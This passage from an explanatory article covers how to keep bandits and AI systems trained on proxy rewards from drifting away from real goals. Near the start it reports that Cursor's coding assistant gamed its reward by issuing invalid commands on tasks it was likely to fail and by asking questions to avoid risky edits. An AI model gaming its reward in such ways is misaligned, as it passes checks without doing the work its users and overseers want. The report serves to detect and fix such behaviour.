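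The team used these predictions only to help select good replies as training examples. For reinforcement learning, the main reward came from annotators' comparisons, but that reward could fail too. The twelfth version beat its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons according to a reward model trained on user traffic, but in only 43.7% according to one trained on internal chats. In the live test, a measure of active users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a large gap between the two reward models' win rates as a warning and tries to keep win rates below 65%, a limit based on only a handful of releases.

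Seven of the eight versions released to the public raised engagement in week-long A/B tests. But Nie and colleagues also define engagement as the goal, so the tests can't show whether users were better off.

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trains its coding assistant on live user responses and can release a new version every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that in an A/B test users kept 2.28% more of the assistant's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. They argue that real users make it harder for a model to get away with exploiting its reward, but they describe two cases in which the assistant did exploit it.

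Cursor discarded examples in which the assistant issued an invalid command. The assistant learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. If success scores +1, failure scores −1 and the chance of success is 30%, an attempt scores −0.4 on average, while a discarded example contributes 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

In the second, the assistant learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed the problem because it was tracking how often the assistant edited code, and it changed the reward when that rate fell sharply. Meta's Love-trained versions had the opposite problem and asked too few questions.

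## Checking a reward after launch

Cursor's staff tracked how often its assistant edited code, which was not part of the reward, and so noticed that it was avoiding risky edits. Other operators also need to track a measure outside the reward, because a proxy that passes every check before launch can still go wrong later through drift, a growing gap between what the reward favours and what the goal outcome favours.

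Optimisation alone can cause drift. Training favours arms whose reward overstates their value (Goodhart's law, discussed in the first section), and staff then write new arms that resemble the winners. Users and arms also change, for example when people tire of a message or an offer expires. A bandit that has rejected an arm hardly ever sends it, so it collects little data that could show the rejection was a mistake.

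In this invented example, a shop rewards its bandit when someone opens a message, and nobody buys without opening a message. Each month, staff try new subject lines for message A and keep whichever gets the most opens. Message B stays the same.

| Month | A: opens | A: buyers per 1,000 | B: opens | B: buyers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24 | 15% | 18 |
| 3 | 22% | 17.6 | 15% | 18 |
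| 6 | 24% | 12 | 15% | 18 |

In the first month, A gets more opens and more sales than B, so the proxy passes the check. By the sixth month, A sells a third less than B, even though its lead in opens has grown from 5 points to 9. The new subject lines attract curious people who don't want to buy.

The shop could hardly tell from the bandit's own records that B sells better than A. Suppose the bandit now sends B to only 1,000 of every 100,000 people. Those 1,000 people make about 18 purchases, give or take 8, so the shop can't rule out that B sells as badly as A.

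### Checks on live traffic

A randomised slice is a small share of traffic for which the system keeps choosing arms at random. The marketplace in the earlier section randomised 10% of its messages, and Comcast's random policy received 5% of traffic. The slice keeps producing data on every arm, so the operator can repeat the arm-level comparison of reward and goal outcome after launch.

Comparing the bandit with a held-back group that stays on the old policy tests the whole bandit, including slow effects such as people muting the app after months of its messages. If purchases fall equally in both groups, the bandit probably isn't the cause. If they fall only under the bandit, the slice can help find the arm responsible. The old policy also needs maintenance, because a held-back group that still gets messages about last year's offers makes the bandit look better than it is.

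Repeating the arm-level comparison on groups of users who joined the slice at different times separates two problems. Suppose the shop ranks its messages by the purchases that users who joined in January made within 30 days, and again within 90 days. If the ranking changes, 30 days was too early to judge. If the 30-day rankings for users who joined in January and June differ, the users or messages have changed.

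How long an operator should wait depends on the goal. Participants in a workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues said that a change in content ranking can take about a month to reach half its eventual effect on a social network's daily users. If the effect approaches its full size exponentially, a one-week test would show about 15% of it and a six-week test about 62%.

Early results sometimes point in the wrong direction. Sigerson and colleagues cite a Facebook experiment that removed some quality signals from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, the group saw about 0.4% more posts and other items, but after two years it was less active overall. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, it lost 0.5% of watch time in the first three weeks, but after three months watch time was higher than in a holdout group. The workshop's participants considered such reversals rare,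 but they were judging changes designed by people, whereas a bandit rewarded for clicks searches for arms like the ones Facebook's quality signals pushed down the ranking.

*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) points out that a treatment can keep affecting people after the early outcomes are measured, which can break the surrogacy assumption behind an index like the Globe's. A bandit usually keeps sending messages for as long as it runs, so a held-back group has to last long enough to cover the later messages.

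Averages can also hide a failure in one group of users, as Pinterest's did. *PROXIMA* (2026) proposes a method that scores an existing proxy's reliability and looks for segments where it fails.

The operator also needs a fallback policy that can take over quickly, and the old policy is the obvious candidate if it still runs for the held-back group. It helps to decide in advance what result will trigger the switch. Testing every week makes a false alarm more likely, as with the twenty rewards in the Netflix section. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real harm.

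### How large must the random slice be?

Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, gives the standard formula for the number of users needed in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d:

n = (z + 0.84)² × 2ω / d²

Here ω is the variance of the outcome between users, which is p(1 − p) for a yes-or-no outcome with probability p. The usual significance test has z = 1.96. Suppose 2% of users buy within 30 days, and the shop wants to detect a difference of 0.2 percentage points between two messages:

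n = 2.8² × 2 × 0.0196 / 0.002² ≈ 77,000 users per message.

For two messages, the slice needs about 154,000 users. If a million new users get a message each month and 5% of them go into the slice, collecting the data takes about three months, plus 30 days to record the last users' purchases. With five messages, collection takes nearly eight months, and drift could do a lot of damage in that time. The shop can shorten the wait by enlarging the slice or by testing only the message the bandit chooses most often and one strong alternative.

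The shop loses few purchases by running the slice. If the slice splits 50,000 users a month evenly between two messages whose purchase rates differ by 0.2 percentage points, 25,000 users get the weaker message and the shop loses about 50 purchases a month.

Large reversals are much easier to detect than small ones. In the earlier example, detecting the gap in month six (1.8% against 1.2%) takes about 6,400 users per message. The gap in month three (1.8% against 1.76%) would take about 1.7 million, so no realistic slice would reveal the reversal when it begins.

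If a held-back group of 10% of users stays on the old policy, detecting a 0.2-point difference between the policies takes about 43,000 users on the old policy and 384,000 on the new one. Because the groups are unequal, this is nearly three times the total needed for an even split, but far fewer users miss out on the new policy if it is better.

### Spotify's advice

Schultzberg's *When Proxy Metrics Break* explains that after an A/B test, Spotify often releases the new version to 90% of users and keeps 10% on the old one for several weeks. The company can then compare retention between the two groups at, for example, six weeks, even if long-term retention takes longer to measure.

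Schultzberg's main example of a proxy is the number of songs people like. Someone who likes a song probably intends to hear it again, so better recommendations should increase likes. A bigger or pulsing like button also increases likes, but those extra likes are weak evidence that people enjoy the music. They might even reduce retention by filling people's libraries with songs they don't love. Schultzberg says he has seen teams raise a proxy by 20% while the long-term measure barely changed, though he gives no data.

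He advises teams to design changes for the long-term outcome and use the proxy only to check that a change works. A bandit picks whichever arm raises the proxy, but the people who write its arms can follow this advice by leaving out options, such as a pulsing button, that are designed only to raise the proxy.

Schultzberg also recommends using several different proxies, since a change that inflates one is unlikely to improve the others. For a bandit, this works best if at least one proxy stays out of the reward. If the operator adds them all into the reward, the bandit can raise the total while making one of them worse.

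He gives a similar warning about predictions of customer lifetime value. If the prediction depends heavily on likes, a team can raise it by getting more likes without making any customer more valuable. He suggests tracking the prediction's components separately and being suspicious when only one rises. The same check would suit a bandit trained on a surrogate index like the Globe's.

### Choosing proxies from past experiments

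A company that has run hundreds of A/B tests can check which early measures moved with the long-term outcome. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured effect in a new experiment and the true effect on the long-term outcome:

quality = c / √(1 + noise / signal)

Here c is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the long-term outcome, signal is how much the true effect on the proxy varies between experiments, and noise is the sampling variance within one experiment. Noise shrinks as the experiment grows, so the best proxy depends on the number of users. In this invented example, the second experiment is 100 times as large as the first:

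| | c | Noise / signal, small test | Quality, small test | Quality, large test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return visits | 0.9 | 8 | 0.30 | 0.87 |
| Clicks | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Clicks are the better proxy in the small test, but return visits are better in the large one. A bandit with heavy traffic resembles the large test, so its operator should care most about c.

Experiments only estimate the true effects, and chance errors shared by a proxy and the outcome it stands for can make the proxy look better than it is, as in the marketplace's alignment check. In a synthetic example by Tripuraneni and colleagues, the true effects on the two metrics have a correlation of 0.2, but the errors have a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance of the true effects, so the measured effects have a correlation of about 0.53. The team therefore fits a statistical model that separates real variation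 between experiments from sampling error. It then chooses weights for a combined proxy as an investor balances return against risk, so two proxies that contain much the same information don't both get a large weight.

They tested the new method on 307 past A/B tests from an industrial recommendation system, scoring the proxy only on tests that weren't used to choose its weights. The score is the proxy's agreements with the long-term outcome minus its contradictions, counting only tests where both results are statistically significant. The new method scored 0.67, and an older way of combining the same three measures scored 0.61 with almost equal sensitivity. The paper gives no uncertainty intervals for these scores.

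Even the new proxy had a quality of only 0.30. If effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, the measured effect on the proxy has the same sign as the true long-term effect about 60% of the time. Many of the errors presumably involve effects close to zero, where a wrong sign does little harm, but the error rate is still a reason to keep checking the goal itself.

The method also assumes that new experiments resemble past ones, and Tripuraneni and colleagues warn that it may work poorly when conditions change a lot, as they do under drift. They report tests on historical experiments but no live use of the method.

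Chou, who works at Netflix, combines the proxy and the goal outcome using a formula that gives the goal more weight as the experiment grows. With the settings from his simulation, including a correlation of 0.8 between the proxy and the goal, the proxy contributes about 99% of the typical size of the combined score with 1,000 users per group, and about 56% with 20,000. Netflix has applied the method to real A/B tests. A bandit's operator could do the same with a randomised slice, relying mostly on the proxy at first and more on purchases as they accumulate.

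### Paying to measure the goal where it matters

Some newer methods use the goal outcome to train the bandit as well as to check it. Researchers have tested the methods in the rest of this section only on benchmarks and simulations, and have reported no deployments.

The Audited Surrogate Bandit, from October 2026, is for cases where the operator can measure the goal but can't afford to do so every time. For example, a health app may see each user's activity automatically but have to pay for a proper health assessment. Lee and Kosorok (2026), in *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, give the bandit a fixed budget of such measurements and a list of candidate policies. Each round works as follows:

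1. The bandit observes the context and chooses an arm, giving more weight to policies that have done well and exploring a little.
2. It calculates how much the result of this arm would help to tell the candidate policies apart.
3. It observes the surrogate and estimates how uncertain the goal outcome still is.
4. It measures the goal outcome with a probability p, which is higher when the result would be more useful and more uncertain.
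5. It updates the weights of the policies.

If all the policies choose the same arm, measuring its outcome doesn't help compare them. Suppose instead that policies with 80% of the weight choose arm A and the rest choose arm B. Ignoring exploration, Lee and Kosorok's formula makes a measurement four times as likely after B as after A. Since the bandit chooses A four times as often, the two arms get about the same number of measurements. This partly solves the shortage of data on unpopular arms, though the bandit never tries an arm that none of its policies recommends.

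More of the measurements then go to users for whom the surrogate's predictions are less accurate. Suppose the planned rate is 10%, half of users open the app, and the typical prediction error is 0.4 for those who open it and 0.1 for those who don't. The basic rule sets the rate at 16% for the first group and 4% for the second, which still averages 10%.

Measuring some people more often than others would bias a simple average, so the bandit learns from a corrected reward:

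h + (Q / p)(Y − h)

Here h is the goal outcome predicted from the context, arm and surrogate, Y is the actual outcome, and Q is 1 if the bandit measured Y and 0 if it didn't. Suppose h = 0.3, Y = 1 and the bandit measures Y with probability p = 0.2. The corrected reward is 0.3 + 5 × 0.7 = 3.8 when the bandit measures Y and 0.3 when it doesn't. The average is 0.2 × 3.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 1, the actual outcome.

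As with the doubly robust estimate, the average stays unbiased even when the prediction is bad, and a good prediction reduces the noise. With h = 0.9, the two possible values are 1.4 and 0.9. They still average 1, and their standard deviation falls from 1.4 to 0.2.

The correction therefore protects the bandit if the surrogate's relationship with the goal drifts, as long as p stays above zero wherever the outcome matters. But the analysis assumes that each arm's average goal outcome in a given context stays the same, so it doesn't cover an arm that becomes less effective over time.

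Lee and Kosorok prove an upper limit on regret, which they measure in the goal outcome against the best policy on the list. Up to logarithmic factors, this limit is the usual one for a contextual bandit multiplied by 1 + √(T/B), where T is the number of rounds and B is the number of rounds in which the bandit measures the goal outcome. The multiplier is 2 if the bandit measures that outcome in every round, 6 if it does so in 4% of rounds and 11 if it does so in 1%. They also show that no method can avoid the square-root dependence on T/B in the worst case.

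A bandit can have much lower regret if it sees the surrogate before deciding whether to measure the outcome. In one constructed case, the surrogate identifies the rare rounds in which the outcome would show which arm is better, though it doesn't show this itself. With 100,000 rounds and 100 measurements, a bandit that decides after seeing the surrogate can keep its expected regret below 0.5, while one that has to decide beforehand can have an expected regret of at least 125.

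In simulations with 100,000 rounds and 3,000 measurements, the full method had lower regret than versions that used only relevance or only uncertainty. It also did better than measuring at random or taking all the measurements at the start.

Lee and Kosorok then used KuaiRec, a public dataset of how people watched videos. The bandit chose one of five videos, the surrogate was whether the person watched for more than seven seconds, and the goal was the share of the video watched. Using the surrogate to decide which outcomes to measure helped most when the budget covered 4–8% of them. With a 2% budget, the initial learning phase used 77% of the measurements, leaving few to redirect. With the largest budgets, both versions measured plenty of outcomes and the difference was small again. At some budgets, using the surrogate lowered regret during learning, but the final policy was about as good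 as the one learned without it.

The method assumes that the operator can pay to observe the goal outcome in the same round. That suits a survey or a laboratory test better than a three-year subscription, whose outcome takes three years to observe. The analysis also assumes that measuring someone doesn't change their later behaviour, which may be false for a survey.

### Keeping surrogate and true feedback apart

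A router chooses which language model should answer each query and, like any bandit, observes only the chosen model's reward. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) fills in some of the missing rewards with predictions for related models. The reward is the answer's accuracy minus a penalty for its cost.

Their July 2026 paper compares two ways of using the predictions. The first trains one learner on both true rewards and predictions, after subtracting an estimate of each model's average error from its predictions. The second runs that learner alongside another trained only on true rewards, and shifts weight towards whichever seems to be doing better.

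If predictions for three other models arrive each round, the main term in the combined learner's regret limit halves, but prediction errors add a second term. The limit for the separated version is roughly the lower of the two learners' limits. On two benchmarks, the average rewards with linear models were:

| Benchmark and weight on cost | No predicted rewards (LinUCB) | Combined | Separated |
|---|---|---|---|
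| SPROUT, low | 0.758 | 0.723 | 0.772 |
| SPROUT, high | 0.611 | 0.541 | 0.627 |
| RouterBench, low | 0.628 | 0.635 | 0.675 |
| RouterBench, high | 0.508 | 0.496 | 0.547 |

In three of these four comparisons, combining the two kinds of reward did worse than LinUCB, a standard upper-confidence-bound method that ignored the predictions. Keeping them separate did better than LinUCB in all four. LinUCB also differs from the new methods in other ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the predictions. With neural networks, the combined version did slightly better than the separated one on SPROUT when the weight on cost was low.

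The guarantees assume that each language model's prediction error is a fixed amount plus random noise, but Sridhar and colleagues found that the errors also depended on the query. When the separated version compares its two learners, it scores the combined one partly on predicted rewards, so overly optimistic predictions could keep that learner's weight too high.

The paper's "true" reward is also an immediate accuracy score. If an operator cares whether users come back next month, accuracy is still a proxy even when separated from the predictions.

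### Learning at several timescales

*MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (Rastogi, Saito and Joachims, NeurIPS 2025) uses fast feedback to narrow the options and slow feedback to choose among them. A lower-level bandit learns from frequent signals such as clicks and produces a small family of policies, for example by training with different weights on clicks and purchases, or by promoting different kinds of content. An upper-level bandit then picks a policy for each user and learns from a slower outcome, such as whether the user returns that week.

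Choosing among a few policies makes better use of scarce data. Suppose 100,000 users each provide one result a week, and the upper level splits them evenly among four policies. If about 40% of users return, one week of data is enough to detect a difference of about 1.2 percentage points between two policies. We could learn very little from the same data about thousands of separate videos.

Rastogi and colleagues illustrate the possible reduction in slow data with a policy that has 50 adjustable parameters. If the policy learns 49 of them well from fast feedback, learning the last one takes about 98% less slow data. The example assumes that the policy can learn nearly everything it needs from clicks, which may not hold when the proxy is badly misaligned.

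They tested the method on three tasks:

| Task | What the upper level chose | Slow outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Five-turn conversations with simulated users | Balance between helpfulness and harmlessness | A language model's rating of the whole conversation |
| Food suggestions for simulated users | How varied the suggestions were | Simulated weekly returns |
| Video recommendations | Which group of videos to promote | Simulated return rate |

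The method achieved better long-term results than policies trained only on the fast signal, though it usually did slightly worse on that signal. The video task used real users' characteristics and viewing histories, but the researchers wrote the rule that linked videos to return visits. The results therefore show that the method can find a long-term preference when one exists in the expected form. Rastogi and colleagues list the lack of public data covering several timescales as a limitation and say they have begun working with companies on real applications.

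The upper level can choose only from the policies it receives. If every policy promotes a different kind of clickbait, the upper level will learn which kind drives away the fewest users, but someone still has to add a better policy to the family.
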